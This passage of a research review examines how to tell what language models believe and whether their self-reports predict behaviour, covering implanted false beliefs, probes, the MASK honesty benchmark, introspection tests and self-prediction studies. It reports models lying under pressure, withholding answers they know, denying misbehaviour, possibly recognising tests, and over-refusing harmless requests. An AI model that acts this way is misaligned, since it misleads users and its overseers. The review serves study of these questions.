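| Earlier event (5) | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Usually | Usually |
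| Subtle technical error (5) | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Usually |
| Egregious error (9) | Honeybees can fly at over 80 miles per hour | Less often | Often not |

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model used a claim by giving it tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate their maintenance budgets. They challenged the claim by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the falsehood in a text, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

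Direct editing worked poorly throughout, often changing one consequence of a claim but not the others. The system prompt worked about as well as training on documents until someone challenged the claim. The model then often abandoned it. Models trained on documents usually defended the claim and sometimes urged the model arguing with them to accept it. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, answers switched sides partway through the reasoning at most about 10% of the time.

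The results for recent events are the weakest evidence. The original model had no information against these claims and often favoured them before any training. It also declined to answer half of the open questions about them, while the trained models declined a fifth, and Slocum and colleagues scored only the answers given. The two middle grades are more informative because training on those claims had to overcome something the model had already learned.

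The trained models might have been pretending to believe the false claims, but two comparisons make this unlikely for the more plausible ones. When Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a claim was true, it did so in answer to simple questions but often stopped when told to scrutinise its reasoning. It also mostly stopped when a wrong answer would have caused real harm, whereas the trained models kept answering as if the subtle errors and the earlier events were true. In another experiment, each training document began with a notice that it was false, yet the models still adopted all but the egregious claims. Models trained on conversations that told them to pretend did not assert the claims once the instruction was removed.

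The models trained on false claims often gave up a claim when a simulated web search returned a detailed page contradicting it. But a page supporting the false claim had a similar effect on the original model, which had not been trained on it. Abandoning a belief when an authoritative source contradicts it is therefore poor evidence that the belief was shallow.

Slocum and colleagues knew what they had trained into the model, but not whether the model believed it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) likewise notes that checking for an implanted belief takes essentially the same methods as checking for any other. Implanting a known falsehood still helps, because researchers can compare the trained model with the original to see what the training changed.

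### The wrong law of gravity

One of the egregious claims was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, so that doubling the distance between two bodies would reduce the force between them to an eighth. The force actually falls to a quarter.

The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems. The law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

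The wording of this request may explain part of the contradiction. In one version, the researchers told the model that the text came from another model "with some false beliefs" and asked what was false. This implies that there is an error to find, which may lower the model's threshold for calling something false. But the same request didn't make every model reject what it had learned. The one trained on the Kansas falsehood quibbled over a detail about an abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed.

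A better control would be to give the gravity model a correct passage about the inverse-square law and ask it what is false in it. If it rejects the correct law as well, it is probably just complying with the request. If it rejects only the cube law, it must have kept some of its original knowledge of physics.

The second result seems more likely, since the model's training must have included the real law many times before the false documents. The model may have two pieces of information about gravity and use whichever one the task cues, much as philosophers' accounts of fragmented belief describe in people. It meets Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement fairly well, because the false law guides its calculations and estimates, but it does badly on their coherence requirement.

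Across the 24 claims, a question with two options, one true and one false, gave results similar to those of an open-ended question. The results changed when the model was given full descriptions of both the true and the false world and had to reason about which was more likely. Models trained on documents then mostly rejected the egregious claims. A researcher who compared only the two-option and open-ended questions would have seen similar results and might have concluded that the belief was secure.

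Schwitzgebel's advice about Juliet also applies to the gravity model. It is better to say that the model calculates with the false law but rejects it on review than to give a plain yes or no about whether it believes the law.

### Why two probes disagreed

Slocum and colleagues also looked for the implanted claims in the models' activations. They trained an ordinary probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, such as whether a named thing was a company or a plant, and applied it to the implanted claims. For most claims, apart from the most egregious ones, the probe classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false.

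But the probe also classified false claims as true when they appeared only in the system prompt, even though models prompted this way often abandoned the claims when challenged. The probe may therefore detect what counts as the right answer in the current conversation, which isn't always what the model would say on reflection. Consistent with this, telling the models to scrutinise their beliefs changed the probe's classifications more for claims in the system prompt than for claims learned from documents.

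The second test was much stricter. Slocum and colleagues trained 20 false claims and 20 true ones into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more subjects on which they did no training. They then trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the last, repeating this for each subject. Unlike the ordinary probe, this "adversarial" probe learned from examples of implanted falsehoods. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods it had not seen, but missed all five about recent events and three of the five about earlier ones.

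A simplified example shows how both results can be right. Suppose activations consisted of just two numbers:

| Statement | First number | Second number | Ordinary probe (first number) | Adversarial probe (first + 2 × second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | 1 | 0 | 1: true | 1: true |
| Ordinary falsehood | −1 | 0 | −1: false | −1: false |
| Implanted truth | 1 | 0 | 1: true | 1: true |
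| Implanted falsehood | 1 | −1 | 1: true | −1: false |

The ordinary probe learned only from the first two rows, where the second number is always zero, so it did not learn to use that number. The adversarial probe's training examples included implanted falsehoods, so it learned to use the second number to detect them.

The second number could be a trace of disbelief or of how the model learned the claim. A woman may remember that she learned one fact at school and another from her sister, and believe both. Slocum and colleagues found that an adversarial probe relied partly on whether a statement seemed normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. Implanting true claims by the same method was meant to rule out traces of the training, but it can't rule out this trace if the false claims were more surprising than the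 true ones.

The probe also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which looks more like disbelief. Researchers could apply the requirement of use by changing the second number for an implanted claim and checking whether the model stops relying on the claim. If its calculations stay the same, the difference is probably irrelevant to what it believes.

Training a model to pass a test of belief makes the test less informative. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever fact appeared between special tags in its prompt. They counted an answer as showing belief if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the tags or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts the model hadn't trained on, the share of such answers rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training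 facts and 86% with 10,000. These beliefs still held up less well under challenge than beliefs instilled by training on documents.

The 9% is hard to interpret. The original model sometimes followed the false fact but nearly always cited its source, and a model can cite a source for something it also believes. Someone who says "according to the timetable, the train leaves at six" usually thinks it does. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the source, which raised the rate further on several tests. They acknowledge that this makes the rate harder to trust as a measure of belief, because a model can learn to leave out the source without changing its view of the fact.

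They therefore also checked how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in the model's intermediate activations while it answered. These words were prominent when the original model was given a false fact, but not when the trained models were. This is useful evidence because the reward depended only on what the model wrote. However, the training may still have changed how the model represents disbelief.

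### Recognising a fact and producing it

Most tests of what models know are multiple choice, which allows them to succeed without knowing the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question:

| Test | Correct without the question | Expected from guessing |
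|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |

The extra options in MMLU-Pro were meant to make guessing harder, but a language model wrote many of them, which seems to have made the wrong answers easier to spot. The high scores show how much information the options contain, but they don't measure how much of it an ordinary model uses. Without the special training, the same small model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

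Even a limited ability to guess from clues in the options makes the standard correction for guessing overestimate what a model knows. Suppose a model knows half of the answers on a test with ten options per question and uses such clues to get 23% of the rest right. It will score 61.5%, and the correction will estimate that it knows 57% of the answers instead of 50%. If it used these clues as well as the specially trained model, the estimate would be 67%.

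Chandak and colleagues recommend "answer matching", in which the tested model answers without seeing any options and a second model, given the correct answer, decides whether the response matches it. On difficult mathematics problems, they measured how closely different grading methods agreed with a program that checks answers by fixed rules. Agreement, corrected for chance much as kappa is, was 0.97 for answer matching with a very small second model, 0.72 for a much larger model that judged answers without having the correct one, and 0.26 for multiple choice. Most of the errors in multiple choice came from counting a model as right when it couldn't produce the answer without the options.

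Several models also ranked differently depending on the method, so the extra marks from multiple choice don't cancel out when models are compared. But answer matching needs questions with a single identifiable answer, so it wouldn't help in coding a model's views on euthanasia.

Free answers can also understate what a model knows. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) measured how well right answers could be told from wrong ones using either a model's probability of generating them or a probe on its activations. The probe revealed 40% more knowledge on average. In some cases it ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. An answer with even a 0.3% chance of being produced on each attempt would appear at least once about 95% of the time. Such knowledge doesn't help a company that wants correct answers from the model, but it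 matters to someone checking whether a model has forgotten a dangerous fact, because the model may know the fact without stating it.

Models can also withhold answers they are able to give. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a few hundred reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who feels incapable. Compared with models trained on the reactions of someone who feels capable, these models were about three to six times as likely to say "I don't know" to factual questions that they could answer correctly. The training had nothing to do with the facts in the questions. Like the workers on Mechanical Turk who hid what they knew, these models seem to have become more reluctant to answer without becoming more ignorant.

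### False beliefs and lies

When a model says something false, it may be mistaken or contradicting what it takes to be true. The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues published in 2025, distinguishes these cases by asking about the same fact twice. One prompt puts the model under pressure to say something false, for example by making it a company's spokesman. Another asks a neutral question to find out what the model believes. The benchmark measures honesty by comparing the two answers, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the truth.

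Suppose a company has recalled a heater because it caught fire:

| Neutral question | As spokesman | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "It was recalled" | "It was never recalled" | True belief, dishonest statement |
| "It was never recalled" | "It was never recalled" | False belief, honest statement |
| "It was never recalled" | "It was recalled" | False belief, dishonest statement that happens to be true |

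A test that checked only the spokesman's statement would fail the first two models for the same reason and pass the third. Ren and colleagues found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest. Such a test would have missed this difference.

MASK's result depends on treating the neutral answer as the model's belief. If the researcher asked the gravity model a neutral physics question, she would record a belief in the cube law. If the model then stated the real law under pressure, MASK would classify that statement as dishonest. If she had asked for a critique instead, she would have recorded a belief in the real law and classified the same statement as honest.

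Ren and colleagues ask a model for its belief more than once, which helps identify models with no settled answer. But if the gravity model gave the cube law every time, repeating neutral questions wouldn't reveal its inconsistency. A researcher should also ask the model to review a text that states the answer it has just given. If the model rejects that answer, the researcher shouldn't call either statement a lie on this evidence alone.

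## Do language models' reports about themselves predict their behaviour?

Nobody can test a language model in every situation it will meet, so it would be useful if its reports about itself predicted whether it would give in to pressure or break a rule. In the broadest comparison so far, such reports predicted very little, and they mostly predicted how AI models in general behave. The evidence for self-knowledge is better in narrower tasks, such as predicting a single reply.

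### Predicting one reply

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict features of their own replies. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its reply would be if it were asked to complete a particular sentence. They then gave it the sentence and compared its reply with the prediction.

Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After training on 30,000 such questions, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time on new tasks. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same kind of facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%), so general ability can't explain the advantage. Like Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers, this one tests whether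 a self-report contains anything an outsider couldn't have worked out.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that differences between the two models, such as in their training data, could produce the same advantage without introspection. Binder and colleagues propose that a model works out internally what it would write and then reads off the second character. Llama is well placed to compute its own reply, but a person can predict her answer to 24 × 7 in the same way, by doing the multiplication, without observing anything about her own mind.

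This explanation also fits the failures. Models couldn't predict features of longer replies, such as the tone of a film review, which they can't work out in one step. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?". This matters much more to someone deciding whether to rely on a model than the second character of a reply does. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

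### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested something closer to observing an internal state. He recorded a model's activations when it read a request about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, and added the resulting pattern to its activations while asking whether it noticed one.

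At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. To succeed, the model had to name the injected concept and report an injected thought before writing the word for it, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. The injections also didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

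The explanation beforehand helped a lot. When Lindsey asked without it whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

In some failures, the model seemed to detect the injected concept but deny it. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which normally denied any injection even though its intermediate activations showed clear signs of detection. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the share of injections it reported from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

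If false alarms started near zero, a more lenient response criterion could explain this change without any gain in sensitivity, because a model with a d' of about 2.3 would produce both sets of figures. But the document also improved the match between injected and named concepts, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits of information out of a possible 3.17, so it may have done more than make the model more willing to say "yes".

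*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) separately measures a model's ability to detect an injected concept and its ability to name it. The researchers record how often the model reports an injection. They then write the start of its reply so that it has to name a concept, whether or not it would have reported an injection. This is much like asking people who said they noticed nothing unusual which side the line was on.

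These experiments are good evidence that some self-reports depend on the internal state they describe. However, a model that can sometimes detect the concept "dust" in its current activations may still be unable to predict how often it would lie for an employer.

### Nine tests of behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour. Their nine evaluations covered factual knowledge, discrimination, lying under pressure, blackmail and other behaviour. They tested six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested the last three both with and without reasoning, which makes twelve entries in total.

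Each evaluation had several conditions. In the one on sycophancy, a condition was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user insisted on a different one. The model's predictions for each subject were then compared with these rates by correlation. A model that predicted the same rate for every subject scored 0, even if that rate was right on average. The table shows the average scores:

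| Who or what supplied the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| **From a description of the situation** | |
| The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, choosing in which of two situations it was more likely to act that way | 0.22 |
| **From the model's record in other conditions** | |
| The model, about itself | 0.19 |
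| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| **From the exact test items** | |
| The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself (averaged) | 0.35 |
| **Without asking any model** | |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The comparison between 0.24 and 0.28 matters most. Suppose a model reads 20 history questions and correctly predicts that it would give in on a third of them. It may know how easily it gives in, or it may know that obscure history questions make most AI models give in. Asking it to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" keeps the history questions the same but no longer asks about the model itself. If models had used knowledge of themselves, their predictions should have been worse when they were asked about AI agents in general. They were slightly better, and the margin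 of error allows an advantage of at most about 0.03 for asking about the model itself.

The correlation of 0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging several answers cancels out their individual quirks. Comparing each model's answers with the behaviour of all the models is more informative. Those answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

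Self-knowledge can't improve predictions where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to each model:

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given random measurement error. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the specific share is about 56%. The specific share ranged from about 4% for factual knowledge, where models found the same subjects hard, to about 97% for an evaluation in which a customer presses an airline's AI agent to break the rules.

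The airline scenarios are also where the overall result looks least secure. They supplied two of the nine evaluations, one on breaking the rules and one on transferring the customer to a human. When shown the exact items, models scored 0.11 and 0.22 when asked about themselves, but −0.09 and 0.02 when asked about agents in general. Each model faced only seven conditions per evaluation, so the difference could easily be chance. Even so, these evaluations were among the best opportunities to detect self-knowledge.

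### Denial and paired choices

Direct questions predicted behaviour poorly, partly because models denied that they would misbehave at all. One of the evaluations, PropensityBench, tests whether models misuse tools under pressure. When asked how often they would do so, models answered 0% in every condition, so their answers could not be used to predict which conditions would lead to more misuse.

The paired question let models compare two situations without stating a rate for either. A model with internal estimates of 5% for one situation and 30% for another could answer "0%" to both direct questions and still choose the second as more likely. As in the experiments on perception, a forced choice removes the need for a response criterion. On PropensityBench, the correlation between models' reports and their behaviour rose from 0.00 with direct questions to 0.21 with paired ones.

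But paired choices also did better on factual knowledge (0.29 against 0.06), where models had no misconduct to deny, so comparing two situations may simply be easier than estimating a rate. Paired choices also needn't reveal information about the model itself, since asking about AI agents in general produced a correlation of 0.26 on PropensityBench.

The one consistent effect of naming the model was to lower estimates of harmful behaviour. Across the six evaluations of such behaviour, models' estimates were lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they were given a description and by 9 points when they were given the exact items. A model's statement that it would never do something is therefore weak reassurance, especially if it also predicts that other models would.

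Blandfort and Pawar checked several other explanations for the weak predictions:

- Random error in the answers was small, with reliabilities between 0.8 and 0.95.
- A list experiment, in which models reported only a count, didn't uncover hidden knowledge. Its correlation with behaviour was 0.00 in the four evaluations where the researchers tried it.
- Models didn't generally seem to be imagining different situations from the ones in the tests. Their answers mostly failed to fit their behaviour in newly written versions of the situations any better.
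- Explaining how the researchers measured the behaviour didn't help, and sometimes made models deny it more.

None of these checks can fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. The most capable models were also hard to assess because, in some evaluations, several of them never misbehaved, which left nothing to predict. They may have recognised the tests. Where a comparison was possible, their direct self-reports were no more accurate than those of smaller models, but the margin of error does not rule out a modest improvement.

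The result is compatible with Binder and colleagues' finding. A model has to compute the first word of a reply to write it, so training could teach it to report a property of that word. But the model may not represent its rate of giving in across 20 conversations while it answers a question about that rate. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models' predictions improved only for similar questions. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before it.

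### A questionnaire written for models

Questionnaires designed for people might understate how well models' self-reports predict their behaviour, because human personality traits may not describe how models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and their answers fell into five traits.

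Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. Three judge models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people's ratings correlated with the judge models' at 0.51 on average, so there were real differences between models that self-reports could have predicted. Self-reports correlated with the people's ratings at only 0.09 (margin of error −0.07 to 0.18).

The questionnaire was very reliable but not valid. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 consistently described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

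Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 that rose to 0.71 after correction for unreliability. The margin of error around 0.40 includes zero, because each correlation compares only 25 models. Models that called themselves verbose hardly wrote more words (a correlation of 0.12), although they may have offered further help more often.

The models' reports also depended on the questionnaire's format. Contreras wrote some items as statements to rate and others as scenarios with four possible responses. The two formats were meant to measure the same tendencies, but the models' rankings on the two were unrelated (a correlation of −0.07).

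Self-reports can look more accurate when other models judge the behaviour than when people do. On "responsiveness", roughly how well a model adapts to the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings and 0.18 with people's. The difference is only just statistically significant, and Contreras didn't correct for testing several traits. But a company that checked its model's self-description only against other models' ratings could miss that people see the model differently.

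### When asking changes the reading

How a model says it feels is harder to check than how it says it will behave. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used linear probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness. They trained these on replies in which a model acted out opposite states, such as happy and sad. They then followed eight models, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, through 100 conversations of ten turns each:

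1. After each reply, they took the average probe reading over its text.
2. They asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9.
3. They took another reading at the point where the model was about to give its number.

The question and answer were then removed, so they couldn't affect the rest of the conversation.

Ratings were only weakly related to the readings taken before the question. Over the ten turns, average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the corresponding readings fell. Even in combinations of model and state with a reliable positive link, the earlier readings explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings. Readings taken after the question explained 13.6% in combinations with a reliable link.

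Asking the model about its feelings changed the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with readings at the start of its reply to the user's real next message. This reactivity wasn't specific to questions about feelings, because asking the model to rate the length of its previous reply changed the readings just as much. Both questions required a number in the same format, so an open question might have a different effect.

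However, when Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activations towards the happy end of the probe, its happiness rating usually rose. Across the four states, such changes moved ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations. But a rating was linked more strongly to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations, about as many as expected by chance. A model's "happiness" rating may therefore depend on its internal state without measuring happiness in particular.

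The probes may detect the feeling a text expresses, whether or not the model has any such state. The second reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so it may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. Among the models tested, larger models' ratings didn't follow the earlier readings more closely than smaller models' did, but even the largest was small compared with today's leading models. Martorell and Bianchi also used compressed versions of the models and didn't let them reason before answering.

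### Asking models about their welfare

Some developers ask models about themselves because the models might have interests that matter morally. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, include welfare assessments. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used self-reports, observations of behaviour, emotion probes and automated interviews about the model's circumstances. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* also lists choices between tasks, trade-offs, longer manual interviews and outside evaluations. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reports that the model also received 20 hours of psychiatry, a much more open format than a numeric scale.

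In the automated interviews, Mythos Preview rated its situation as mildly negative 43.2% of the time, neutral 20.9% and mildly positive 33.8%. According to *Section 5*, a summary of the assessment, it warned in 83% of interviews that training might have made its self-reports unreliable. *Model Welfare*, another summary of an Anthropic card, describes how seven Claude models rated 18 topics numerically. They gave the lowest ratings to model retirement and models' lack of influence over their successors.

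Newer assessments still include self-reports. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic used a "streamlined" assessment covering the model's attitude to its circumstances and its apparent emotions during training and use. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the model gave a 41% chance that its own interests matter morally, compared with 24% for Mythos. The model also warned against taking its self-reports at face value. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi found few surprises in the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2.

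Martorell and Bianchi's results apply most directly to ratings of how a model feels at that moment. They note that earlier comparisons between numeric ratings and emotion probes, including Anthropic's, read the probes only after the question. Ratings of lasting circumstances, such as the prospect of retirement, may depend less on a passing state, but they could still be generic. A model's warning about its own reliability could be generic too.

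Researchers could test this by asking Mythos how AI systems in general would rate the same circumstances, and by asking other companies' models to rate their own circumstances. If all the answers were mildly negative, the rating would be weak evidence about Mythos in particular. Researchers could also compare what models say with the tasks they choose. If a model says it dislikes a kind of work, it should keep avoiding that work when it has to carry out the task it picks, whichever option comes first.
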